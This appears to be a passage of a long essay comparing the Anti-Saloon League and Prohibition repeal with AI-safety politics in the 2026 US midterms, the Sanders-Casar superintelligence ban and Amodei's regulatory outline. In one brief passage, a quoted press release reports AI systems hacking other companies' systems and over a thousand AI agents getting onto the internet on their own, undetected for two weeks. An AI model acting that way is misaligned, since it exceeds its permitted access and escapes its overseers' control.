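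The amendment's second section also offered the drys a ban on bringing liquor into any state in violation of that state's laws, which put the protection of the Webb-Kenyon Act into the Constitution. Senators rejected a further clause that would have let Congress regulate or ban saloons, because they feared it would preserve federal control.

### How did the votes go?

The Senate approved the Twenty-first Amendment in mid-February 1933 by 63 votes to 23. The House followed on February 20 by 289 to 121, fifteen votes more than the required two-thirds majority.

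This was still the House elected in 1930, since the new members did not take their seats until March. Apart from a few replacements, its members were the same ones who had cast only 187 wet votes eleven months earlier. The two questions differed, and some members may have disliked the earlier proposal's wording. Still, the gain of about a hundred votes must have come mostly from members who switched. By contrast, more than half the drys' net gain between 1914 and 1917 had come from new members.

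The 1932 election seems a better explanation for the sudden change than falling revenue. Federal income was already falling steeply when the House voted in March 1932. By February 1933 voters had removed Hoover and many of his allies, though the Depression was the main reason for that result.

#### The beer bill

On March 13, 1933, nine days after he took office, Roosevelt asked Congress to legalize beer without waiting for the states to ratify repeal. The new House agreed the next day by 316 to 97, and the Senate on March 16 by 43 to 30. The final law, passed about a week after his request, ended the federal ban on beer while the Eighteenth Amendment was still in force. It did so by redefining "intoxicating" to allow beer and wine of up to 3.2 percent alcohol by weight. The law took effect on April 7 in the 21 states whose own laws permitted it.

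To see what explained these votes, Poelmans, Dove and Taylor (2017), in *The politics of beer*, compared them with members' party and general ideology, and with Roosevelt's vote share, the size of the brewing industry and the damage from the Depression in their states. Party and brewing interests made a difference. Senators were no more likely to support beer if their states had voted strongly for Roosevelt or lost many manufacturing jobs.

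This suggests that organized producers mattered more than voters at this stage, but the test could easily miss voters' influence. People voted for Roosevelt for many reasons, so his share of the vote is a poor measure of their views on beer. Comparing states can also show only whether the worst-hit ones behaved differently, not whether the nationwide Depression made Congress as a whole more willing to legalize beer.

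#### The state elections

State elections began in April 1933 and were held almost weekly in the summer. The drys hoped to find thirteen states to block repeal, and kept naming new ones as likely strongholds. The table gives some of the results Davis reports.

| Month | State | Result | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Michigan | 3 to 1 for repeal | First to vote; even rural areas voted 2 to 1 for repeal |
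| May | New York | 88 percent for repeal | New York City voted 41 to 1 |
| June | Indiana | 2 to 1 for repeal | The drys had called it the first real battleground |
| July | Alabama, Arkansas | 3 to 2 for repeal | First tests in the South |
| July | Tennessee | About 52 percent for repeal | The closest wet victory |
| September | Maine | 2 to 1 for repeal | The first state to go dry, in 1851 |
| November | North and South Carolina | Against repeal | The only two dry victories |

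Historians disagree on how many states voted, with Kyvig counting 37 and Davis 43. Kyvig puts the overall vote at 72.9 percent for repeal.

Pennsylvania, Utah and Ohio, the League's home state, voted for repeal on November 7, 1933. Their conventions ratified the amendment on December 5, bringing the total to 36 states and ending national Prohibition 288 days after Congress proposed repeal.

The state conventions clearly sped up repeal, though it is less certain that they changed the result. The wets won by such large margins, even in rural Michigan, that many legislatures would probably have ratified too. But the vote was much closer in Alabama, Arkansas and Tennessee, and drys in rural seats could have blocked ratification in one chamber for years. Winning the thirteen states needed to stop repeal would have been difficult for the drys but not out of the question.

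### Did people change their minds?

Prohibition was repealed within fifteen years of its ratification without a wholesale change in citizens' preferences, according to Munger and Schaller's *The Prohibition-Repeal Amendments* (1997). They compared how state legislatures voted in the campaign for Prohibition with how states voted on repeal. They conclude that producers such as brewers had failed to mobilize effectively in 1919, and that an alliance between moral and economic arguments for Prohibition had broken up by 1933.

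Some evidence supports this view. The legislatures of 1919 were drier than their voters, so comparing them with the voters of 1933 exaggerates the change. Drys had also told people for years that Prohibition brought prosperity, an argument that became useless in the Depression. According to Blocker's article in Skeptic, surveys in the late 1930s found that about two-fifths of Americans still favored national Prohibition, well above the 27 percent who had voted to keep it in 1933. Some people evidently voted for repeal because of jobs or taxes and still had doubts about drink.

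But "preferences" can mean a person's view of drinking or of a law. Views of drinking may have changed little, while views of the law clearly did change, as García-Jimeno's referendum figures show, even if the Depression and new voters account for part of the rise. The electorate had also changed, because women in most states gained the vote only in time for the 1920 election. A voter who disliked saloons in both 1916 and 1933 could have voted dry the first time and wet the second because the law had turned out to be stricter and more damaging than expected.

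Schrad's *Constitutional Blemishes* uses punctuated equilibrium, a theory from political science, to explain why repeal came so suddenly. In this theory, policies stay fixed for long periods and then change quickly. Institutions absorb pressure for change during the stable periods. In the 1920s, for example, the amendment seemed permanent, so Congress responded to complaints by discussing how to enforce the law better. Rapid change begins when a crisis draws attention to a different side of the issue. Politicians then start to watch and copy one another, which makes each further change easier.

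Schrad classified 2,593 magazine articles about liquor policy published between 1890 and 1950. In 1925 fewer than a third of the articles favored Prohibition, and the proportion kept falling. Coverage before repeal was two or three times heavier than before the Eighteenth Amendment. Other countries and some American states were also abandoning their bans. Schrad treats the Depression as the immediate cause of repeal, much as the First World War had been the immediate cause of Prohibition.

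His account explains why opinion could turn against Prohibition for years before any law changed. It is less useful for prediction, since almost any rapid reform could fit the pattern after the fact. The magazine evidence is useful mainly because it shows hostility to Prohibition well before the crash, though the writers may have turned against it earlier than their readers.

Repeal probably would not have come as early as 1933 without the Depression, which discredited the party defending Prohibition and gave people with mixed feelings a practical reason to vote against it. But the Depression could not have done this so easily if the law had been popular. By 1930 Prohibition had few defenders in the large cities, and the League, with less money and without Wheeler, could no longer frighten Congress. Organized wets had persuaded few voters before the crash, but they had prepared an amendment,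 a party and a method of ratification for when the public was ready.

The League might have saved part of Prohibition by accepting a milder law. Blocker thinks it possible that a law allowing beer and light wine could have met the demand for jobs and tax revenue in 1933 while still restricting spirits. The League had refused that compromise when it was strong, and by the time Congress legalized beer, the drys had nothing left to offer in exchange for keeping the rest of the law.

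## Could voters worried about AI risk gain the same leverage?

Before it lost its hold on Congress, the League showed how much a determined minority could get from politicians who cared more about re-election than about liquor. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) would like similar power. They fear that companies will build AI systems more capable than people and lose control of them, or that somebody will use such systems to do enormous harm. An AI-risk voting bloc would consist of voters who choose candidates by their positions on these dangers.

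The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 were the first real test of AI as an election issue. Many voters were hostile to the industry and donors spent heavily on both sides, but there is little sign that many people switched parties over AI. Nobody writing about AI politics seems to have compared these campaigns with the League's, so the comparison below relies only on the historical record of each.

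The League's threat worked under six conditions, and voters worried about AI meet them unevenly.

| Condition | The League | Voters worried about AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who will switch | Probably enough to beat Herrick in 1905 | Many worried, few known to have switched |
| A network that reaches them | Protestant churches | Unions and local groups, which exist for other reasons |
| A simple, lasting demand | Close the saloons | Several demands, which change with the technology |
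| Neutrality between parties | Backed drys in both | Attempted, but the issue is drifting toward the Democrats |
| Close races | Some | Some |
| Weaker opponents | Divided, then damaged by the war | Unpopular and divided, but very rich |

### Who paid for the AI campaigns?

Most of the money went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million as of November 6, with $44.4 million from committees that wanted stronger rules and $27.9 million from committees on the industry's side. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million, from a different tracker.

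| Group | What it wanted | Main backers | General election result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, and one federal law in place of state laws | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First | Binding rules for the most advanced AI | Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
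| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger rules, and to make AI money a liability | Tech workers and teachers' unions | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | To make AI a Democratic issue | Democratic donors | All six targets lost |

The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had helped write New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and committees on the safety side spent between $15 million and $19 million for him, depending on the estimate. He lost to Micah Lasher, whom neither side had backed. Lasher received 39 percent of the vote and told the AI companies that he would not take direction from them, according to Fortune (2026).

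### Did the groups defeat anybody?

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had the best record. All ten candidates they opposed lost, or eleven if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed, is counted twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than forty House seats from Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

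Party explains most of the other results too. Public First vouched for its Republicans on AI as it did for its Democrats, but most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by Leading the Future, beat the Republican Scott Singer, supported by Public First. If many voters had chosen candidates by their AI policy, the results should have followed the networks' endorsements more closely than party labels.

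The most interesting defeat was Jimmy Gomez's. Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist, so the swing against Republicans cannot explain the result. Guardrails Alliance had attacked him for taking the AI industry's support, but the two candidates differed on much besides AI, and the group's budget was small. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group had set aside $1.2 million for that race and two others combined.

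#### The Senate race in South Carolina

Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Federal filings show it spent $3.2 million, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", after the large computing facilities that companies are building to run AI. Andrews won, and promised in her victory speech that local people, not billionaires or data center companies, would make decisions about their communities (Hendrix, 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*).

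This is the best evidence that industry money can hurt the candidate it is meant to help. But a Democratic year also helped Andrews, and the nickname was about data centers, which people can dislike without fearing advanced AI. The evidence for the League's influence in Ohio in 1905 was that Governor Herrick lost while his running mate won on the same ballot. A similar comparison between Graham and the other Republicans on South Carolina's ballot would be stronger evidence than her defeat alone.

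#### Choosing races

A group can also improve its record by backing candidates who are already likely to win. CNBC reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries by summer, but that count doesn't show how many would have won without help. The group then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Five days before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

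The AI committees copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Tomorrow Together instead targeted Republicans in competitive seats, but many of them were going to lose anyway in a strongly Democratic year. The League's boast about the seventy Ohio legislators benefited in the same way, since some of them would have left office whatever the League did.

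The boast still helped the League, because politicians believed it. Something similar may be happening with AI. Before the election, Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, said the test was whether industry-backed candidates lost and whether people understood AI as a central reason (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Two days after the vote, Sean Spicer, President Trump's former press secretary, wrote that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should win the issue back by 2028 (Spicer, 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). Spicer is one commentator with a policy to promote, but his reaction is roughly the one Wheeler wanted from Ohio's politicians after 1905.

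### Would worried voters switch?

In the exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, a far larger share than the League could ever claim. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) treats opposition to data centers as a force in key races. But voters can call any number of issues a major factor, and someone who would have voted Democratic anyway can sincerely say that AI was one.

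Other figures suggest a much smaller group. In an October NBC poll, 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters were most concerned about the economy and preferred the Democrats on almost every issue.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed having a data center in their community backed Democrats. It also reports that most Republicans opposed having one but voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. These Republicans were like the Ohio churchgoers whom politicians could ignore because they voted Republican even though they disliked saloons.

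By the League's arithmetic, a bloc's leverage depends on how many of its members switch their votes. Suppose the 3 percent were a real bloc, and half of them normally voted for a candidate they wanted to defeat. If all of that half switched to his opponent, his margin would fall by 3 percentage points, enough to decide a close race. If only a fifth of the bloc normally supported him, because most already belonged to the other party, his margin would fall by 1.2 points. If most of that fifth stayed loyal to their party, his margin would barely change.

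Reason's writer thinks skeptics have read too much into the 3 percent figure. Almost nobody would have given that answer in 2024, and many of the people who named the cost of living were also angry about data centers, which they blame for higher electricity prices. That is a fair argument about the election, but it gives little support to the idea of a bloc concerned with AI risk. Voters who are angry about electricity bills will be satisfied when the bills come down, however dangerous the AI in the data centers becomes.

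In January 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 Americans online. It found that 69 percent expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful, while 17 percent expected it to be mostly beneficial. It also found that 57 percent thought AI was moving too fast and 2 percent too slowly. The belief that an AI-risk bloc would need is therefore already common. Nobody has measured how many of these people would, because of that belief, vote for a candidate they otherwise disliked.

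One candidate in the November elections came close to running on AI risk. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and for a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. He said AI was the most important issue of the campaign, though he tied it to jobs and the cost of living, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). He beat Mike Rogers, whom a pro-AI group had supported with about $1 million. His win shows that a candidate can take this position and carry a competitive state in a good year for Democrats. It would take a poor year for Democrats, or a Republican with the same position, to show whether the position brings in votes.

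### Data-center referendums

The clearest defeat for the industry came in local ballot measures, most of which proposed bans, pauses or tighter zoning rules for data centers. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures, according to Gage. Nearly twenty of these were in Ohio, the League's home state. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, though Reason magazine counts two wins. Fortune reports an average margin of 49 points, or roughly three votes to one.

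These measures resemble local option and have similarly broad support. A Republican who wants to keep a data center out of town can vote for a ban and for every Republican on the ballot. Because voters don't have to give anything up, the result shows how many people hold an opinion but not how strongly they hold it. Data center opponents won because they were a large majority, and a large majority doesn't need the League's methods.

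Local campaigns helped train the League's volunteers and voters, and local opposition to data centers could do the same for an AI-risk bloc. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers have already won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But statistical studies of Prohibition found that dry counties did not make a statewide ban more likely, and the link from zoning to the control of advanced AI is much weaker than the link from a dry county to a dry state. A company refused by one town can build its data center in another and develop the same AI.

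*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor analysis that found more than 130 Democratic campaigns for federal office or governor ran ads against tech companies or data centers. Yet Democrats who focused their advertising on data centers tended to do worse than those who did not. *Reason* suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the ads no longer set the Democrats apart. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to try the subject. If *Reason* is right, these races resemble the ones where both candidates were dry. The League stayed out of those because its voters had nobody to punish.

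The New York primary may have been another such race. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan, so a voter who cared only about that issue could reasonably have chosen either candidate.

### Is money a substitute for voters?

The safety and populist committees outspent the industry's side by about $1.60 to $1. That is an achievement, but spending is a poor measure of how many voters they can deliver. The League had rich donors too, and it used their money to pay speakers, printers and superintendents who kept in touch with its supporters, whereas a super PAC mostly buys advertising.

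Curi reports that Public First and Leading the Future together spent more than $50 million in nearly fifty races, and that their television and digital ads largely avoided AI. Fortune (2026) found that ads paid for by AI and crypto companies in the March Illinois primaries promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies, and only occasionally alluded to the companies' own industries. Such ads may win a seat for a friendly candidate, but a voter who responds to a promise about Trump has not agreed to vote on AI next time, and the committee has not learned the voter's name or opinion of AI.

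Politicians may still fear money. White thinks that much of Fairshake's influence in Congress came from its reputation for winning, and that its defeats in 2026 have damaged that reputation. The other side can also match money, which it cannot do with committed voters. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Axios that he began giving because he did not want politicians to fear a rich industry committee. Other donors cited the same reason. Their gifts may have canceled the industry's threat without creating one of their own, much as two opposed minorities do in the model by Bouton and colleagues.

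Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks the industry's threat backfired in New York. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026), he says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of the seat. Calvin was on Bores's side of the argument, and the story leaves out the $15 million or more that others spent promoting Bores. Voters' resentment and that advertising could both have helped Bores, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

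Dependence on a few donors is a greater risk for the AI groups than it was for the League. Opponents accused the Rockefellers of buying Prohibition, although the family paid for only a small part of the League's national spending. Anthropic alone has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. According to Sledge, the company stipulated that the money could not be used on elections, but opponents are unlikely to emphasize that. When an AI company funds a campaign to regulate AI, people may also suspect that it wants rules its rivals will find harder to meet.

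The industry's side has the same problem. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

### Who could reach the voters?

The churches gave the League a weekly audience that trusted the speaker. No organization focused on AI risk has an audience of that size. In March 2026, a protest in San Francisco against the race to build advanced AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. The most promising networks already exist for other reasons, as the churches did. Teachers' unions, for example, help fund Guardrails Alliance, and they have members, meetings and experience getting people to vote.

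A union that usually supports Democrats could probably turn out members for a Democrat who favored AI rules. Persuading them to vote for a Republican for the same reason would be much harder, and the League's threat depended on asking voters to cross party lines.

The tech workers behind Guardrails Alliance are few, but they have expert knowledge and can put pressure on their employers, as Brockman discovered. The League never had this kind of influence, which does not depend on elections.

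### A demand that lasts

For twenty years the League asked for one thing that anybody could understand. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, doubts that a campaign on AI risk could do the same. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* makes the fullest case against trying. He wrote it two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, when several groups were hoping to turn public worry into a movement.

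Leicht argues that people join a movement for a broad idea and a specific demand, and judge the movement by whether it gets what it demanded. If the leaders then change the demand, some members feel betrayed and the movement splits. But good AI policy has to change, because researchers do not yet know which rules would work and the technology keeps changing. Leicht gives the example of a campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, or for a legal limit based on the computing power used in training. He thinks either would be unworkable by now. Smaller demands, such as transparency rules or protection for whistleblowers, are more useful but do not excite anybody.

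He adds that a movement can survive changing its demands if it has a visible measure of success. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but a fall in the risk of human extinction is invisible.

The League's history supports this second point but complicates the first. The League moved from demanding local option to statewide bans to a constitutional amendment without a serious split. Each demand served the same goal, and the League could print maps showing the dry territory growing. Its subscribers also had no vote on policy, so a disappointed faction could not force a split. An AI group run the same way could adjust its demands more easily than Leicht suggests, but it would have no similar map to show its progress.

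The demand closest to "close the saloons" is probably a ban on superintelligence. It is short, and it would not go out of date with each new model. But lawmakers would have to define superintelligence, as Congress had to define "intoxicating", and voters could not check whether the definition was good.

Leicht's other comparison is with the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different grievances behind one demand. Their unity did not carry over to other issues after the referendum. Similarly, once the League had won, it could not find a new purpose that kept its subscribers.

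### Can AI stay out of party politics?

The League needed dry voters who would support either party. The AI networks also saw the need to work with both parties. Public First and Leading the Future each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and by October Leading the Future had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. Its spokesmen pointed out that an AI law would need sixty votes in the Senate, which neither party is likely to have alone.

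Both parties offer some basis for support. Republican voters dislike data centers too. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate contest in June after months of public defiance on AI safety, Axios reports. In 2025, U.S. senators voted almost unanimously to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht credits popular opposition that reached them through figures on the right such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

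But the 2026 campaign pulled the issue toward the Democrats. Tomorrow Together attacked only Republicans. Thomas of Guardrails Alliance described opposition to the administration on AI as "a very important place for Democrats to be stepping into", although her group had also opposed Gomez. Some Democrats criticized the group for opposing him, because defeating Democrats might help elect Republicans less interested in regulation. An exit poll by Hart Research for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power has a stake in that result, but the result agrees with the other polling.

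An advantage for one party on AI regulation helps its candidates but weakens a voting bloc. Once voters see regulation as a Democratic cause, a worried Republican can act on it only by leaving the party, and Democratic politicians can take worried Democrats for granted. Some advocates fear a repeat of American climate politics, in which a universal concern became identified with one party. Repeal was also tied to one party. The wets aligned themselves with the Democrats and won when the Democrats did, but that took a landslide, and the AI groups could hardly plan on another.

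Spicer's article suggests the opposite. If Republicans decide they lost votes over AI and compete on the issue, the parties could end up closer together by 2028 than in 2026.

### Close races and rich opponents

Of the conditions that gave the League leverage, close races have changed least since 1905. Bores came within a few thousand votes of Lasher, who won with only 39 percent. Crowded primaries like theirs suit a small bloc, especially one whose members will not leave their party, because a Republican can vote against one Republican by choosing another. The League often lacked this option in its early years.

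The strength of its opponents is harder to judge. The industry has almost unlimited money, but it is unpopular and divided. Leading the Future says it has raised more than $140 million, and it ended the campaign with over $20 million unspent and promised to return in 2028. Anthropic funded one side and OpenAI's president the other, much as distillers and brewers once failed to defend each other. The side supported by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races that news organizations had called by the morning after the election, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

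More important for the electoral arithmetic, few voters seem ready to punish a politician for regulating AI. Only 18 percent of Blue Rose's respondents were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, and there is no sign of an organized bloc among them. Many drinkers were similarly unorganized before the saloons closed. People who use AI every day might become much more determined if a law restricted the tools they rely on.

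### Should anyone try to organize these voters?

Leicht thinks the attempt would do more harm than good. He argues that politicians care about an anti-AI movement as a sign of a wider public mood, not for its 5,000 votes. If reporters discover that wealthy donors built the movement, politicians will dismiss that mood too, including the real opposition that would have existed anyway. He also fears that the public will judge careful policy experts by the movement's worst moments. That fear has some basis. In April 2026 the police arrested a young man after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. The man had reportedly posted messages on the public server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation, but news outlets still reported the connection.

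Leicht's objection holds for a group that can produce phone calls but not votes, but it is much weaker against one that has already defeated a candidate. The League's methods were no secret, and politicians obeyed it because of the votes it could deliver, not because they thought it was a spontaneous movement. And 5,000 votes can matter a good deal, since that many people switching from Lasher to Bores would have reversed the result of the New York primary.

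Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First makes the main case for organizing. He told Transformer that Congress will pass AI laws one way or another, and that the organized groups that take part will shape them. If people worried about catastrophe do not take part, he says, the laws will leave out their concerns.

Organizers would also have to decide whom to recruit. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, wants to "take side roads to get to the destination" by working with parents, people who fear for their jobs and people who live near data centers. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make online videos about AI safety, argues that a mass movement has to include many people from outside the field.

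In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab reported a randomized trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation. Signing a petition is much easier than voting against one's party, and British readers may differ from American voters. Still, the trial suggests that extinction, the harm an AI-risk bloc would care about most, is the least likely to move people to act.

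Leicht draws the opposite lesson from the same facts. He argues that if people join because of jobs, children and electricity bills, those subjects will take over and the movement will end up demanding laws that do nothing about catastrophe. He prefers separate groups with narrow causes. His model is Encode, which used its identity as a youth organization to push for laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

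The temperance movement tried both broad and single-issue campaigning. The WCTU took up many causes and won few bans. The League united supporters such as Rockefeller and the Methodists, who wanted the saloon closed for different reasons, without asking them to adopt each other's causes.

By that standard, a coalition over AI should be judged by whether its members want the same law. Parents, unions and people who fear extinction might all support mandatory safety testing before a company releases a powerful system, for different reasons. It is harder to see what law would unite people who fear extinction with a town that objects to noise and higher bills, since a cheaper electricity contract would end the town's interest in AI. The town's voters could still help elect a candidate, but they would have no reason to punish that candidate for later voting against AI safety.

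## Would an AI law won by a determined minority last?

Prohibition had four weaknesses that a law on advanced AI could share: legislators who voted for it without believing in it, a text stricter than many supporters expected, poor enforcement, and opponents who organized while its supporters drifted away. Congress has not yet passed a law on advanced AI, but several proposals are detailed enough to check for these weaknesses.

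### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced one of the strictest proposals on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI work, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", if somebody could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill itself as covering systems that beat people in most domains, which is somewhat narrower. The difference matters because the strongest models already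 match skilled people at many kinds of work.

The pause would cover systems whose training took 10²⁵ or more calculations. It would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could face up to twenty years in prison.

The sponsors say the companies have shown that they cannot control what they build. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announcing the bill, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. It also says that in another incident, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet by themselves, and the company took nearly two weeks to find out. All three companies had earlier promised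 to stop or delay work that they could not make safe, but the sponsors say none has taken meaningful steps to back this up.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who support the bill. The engineer, speaking for himself, said he thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

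### Is the text broader than its supporters expect?

Many people expected Prohibition to cover only spirits, until the Volstead Act set its limit at 0.5 percent alcohol. Some critics think the word "superintelligence" could mislead voters in the same way.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) bases this case on the bill's list of six "precursor" characteristics, which are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. One is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors said in a September press release that current models can automate such research. So by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have. Reason adds that the criminal penalties would cover reckless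 violations as well as deliberate ones.

Other listed traits include the ability to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Read literally, a ban on the ability to deceive could cover any chatbot that can write a convincing lie. Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI, and praised the medical breakthroughs AI might bring.

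Reason's reading of the text seems right. The sponsors would probably accept part of the charge, since they want to stop the leading companies' current work. They may not want to take existing products away from the public, but a ban on possessing and deploying a system with a listed trait could do that.

Congress defined "intoxicating" in the Volstead Act only after the states had ratified the amendment, whereas the AI bill defines its terms in the same text as the ban, so legislators can read the definitions before they vote. But the Volstead limit was easy to apply, because an inspector could test a barrel of beer. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence, so officials and courts would have to decide how far the ban reached.

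The bill has already failed to win over some likely supporters. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wants a federal AI agency and can see arguments for a temporary pause. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill because it would impose a permanent ban in one country alone. He did not object to Sanders's social media post, which mentioned only a pause. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The League faced a similar division between people who wanted saloons closed and people who wanted no alcohol at all, but that division appeared mainly after the law had passed.

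Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. He thought the bill might attract some Republicans. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already planned a bill that included a temporary ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

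### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would regulate the companies without stopping them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
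- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.
- The government could control the pace of the most advanced work and block risky training.

Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Enforcement would also be milder than under Prohibition. In June, Anthropic proposed civil penalties that would rise with repeated violations and depend on a company's worldwide revenue, according to Quartz (2026).

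This outline avoids the Volstead Act's worst mistake because nobody would lose a product they already use. But Amodei runs one of the companies it would regulate, and opponents have used that against the plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

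In 1888 New York's Republicans offered high license fees, which stalled the Prohibition Party without closing many saloons. A law limited to testing and reports could have a similar effect, by satisfying moderate voters before anybody settled the harder question of when to stop. Supporters of a ban might compare the outline with those fees, though that would be a little unfair, because a power to block training is much stronger.

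### Is AI easier to police than liquor?

Prohibition closed the legal breweries quickly, because they were large and everybody knew where they were. The government had much more trouble with bootleggers and households, who could make alcohol from grain or fruit with cheap equipment. Training one of the strongest AI models is more like running a brewery than making alcohol at home.

| | Illegal liquor in the 1920s | The strongest AI models | Models anyone can download |
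|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to make it | Grain, sugar or fruit and a simple still | Thousands of specialized chips, a data center and expert staff | Nothing, since copying a file is enough |
| Who can make it | Millions of people | A handful of companies | Anyone with a copy |
| What inspectors can look for | Small stills, trucks and bars | Chip sales, electricity use and large buildings | Very little |

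Suppose a modern AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Reaching the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would then take one chip about 317 years, or a thousand chips a little under four months. A household could not do this, and a few companies supply most of the chips, so officials could start with those companies' sales records.

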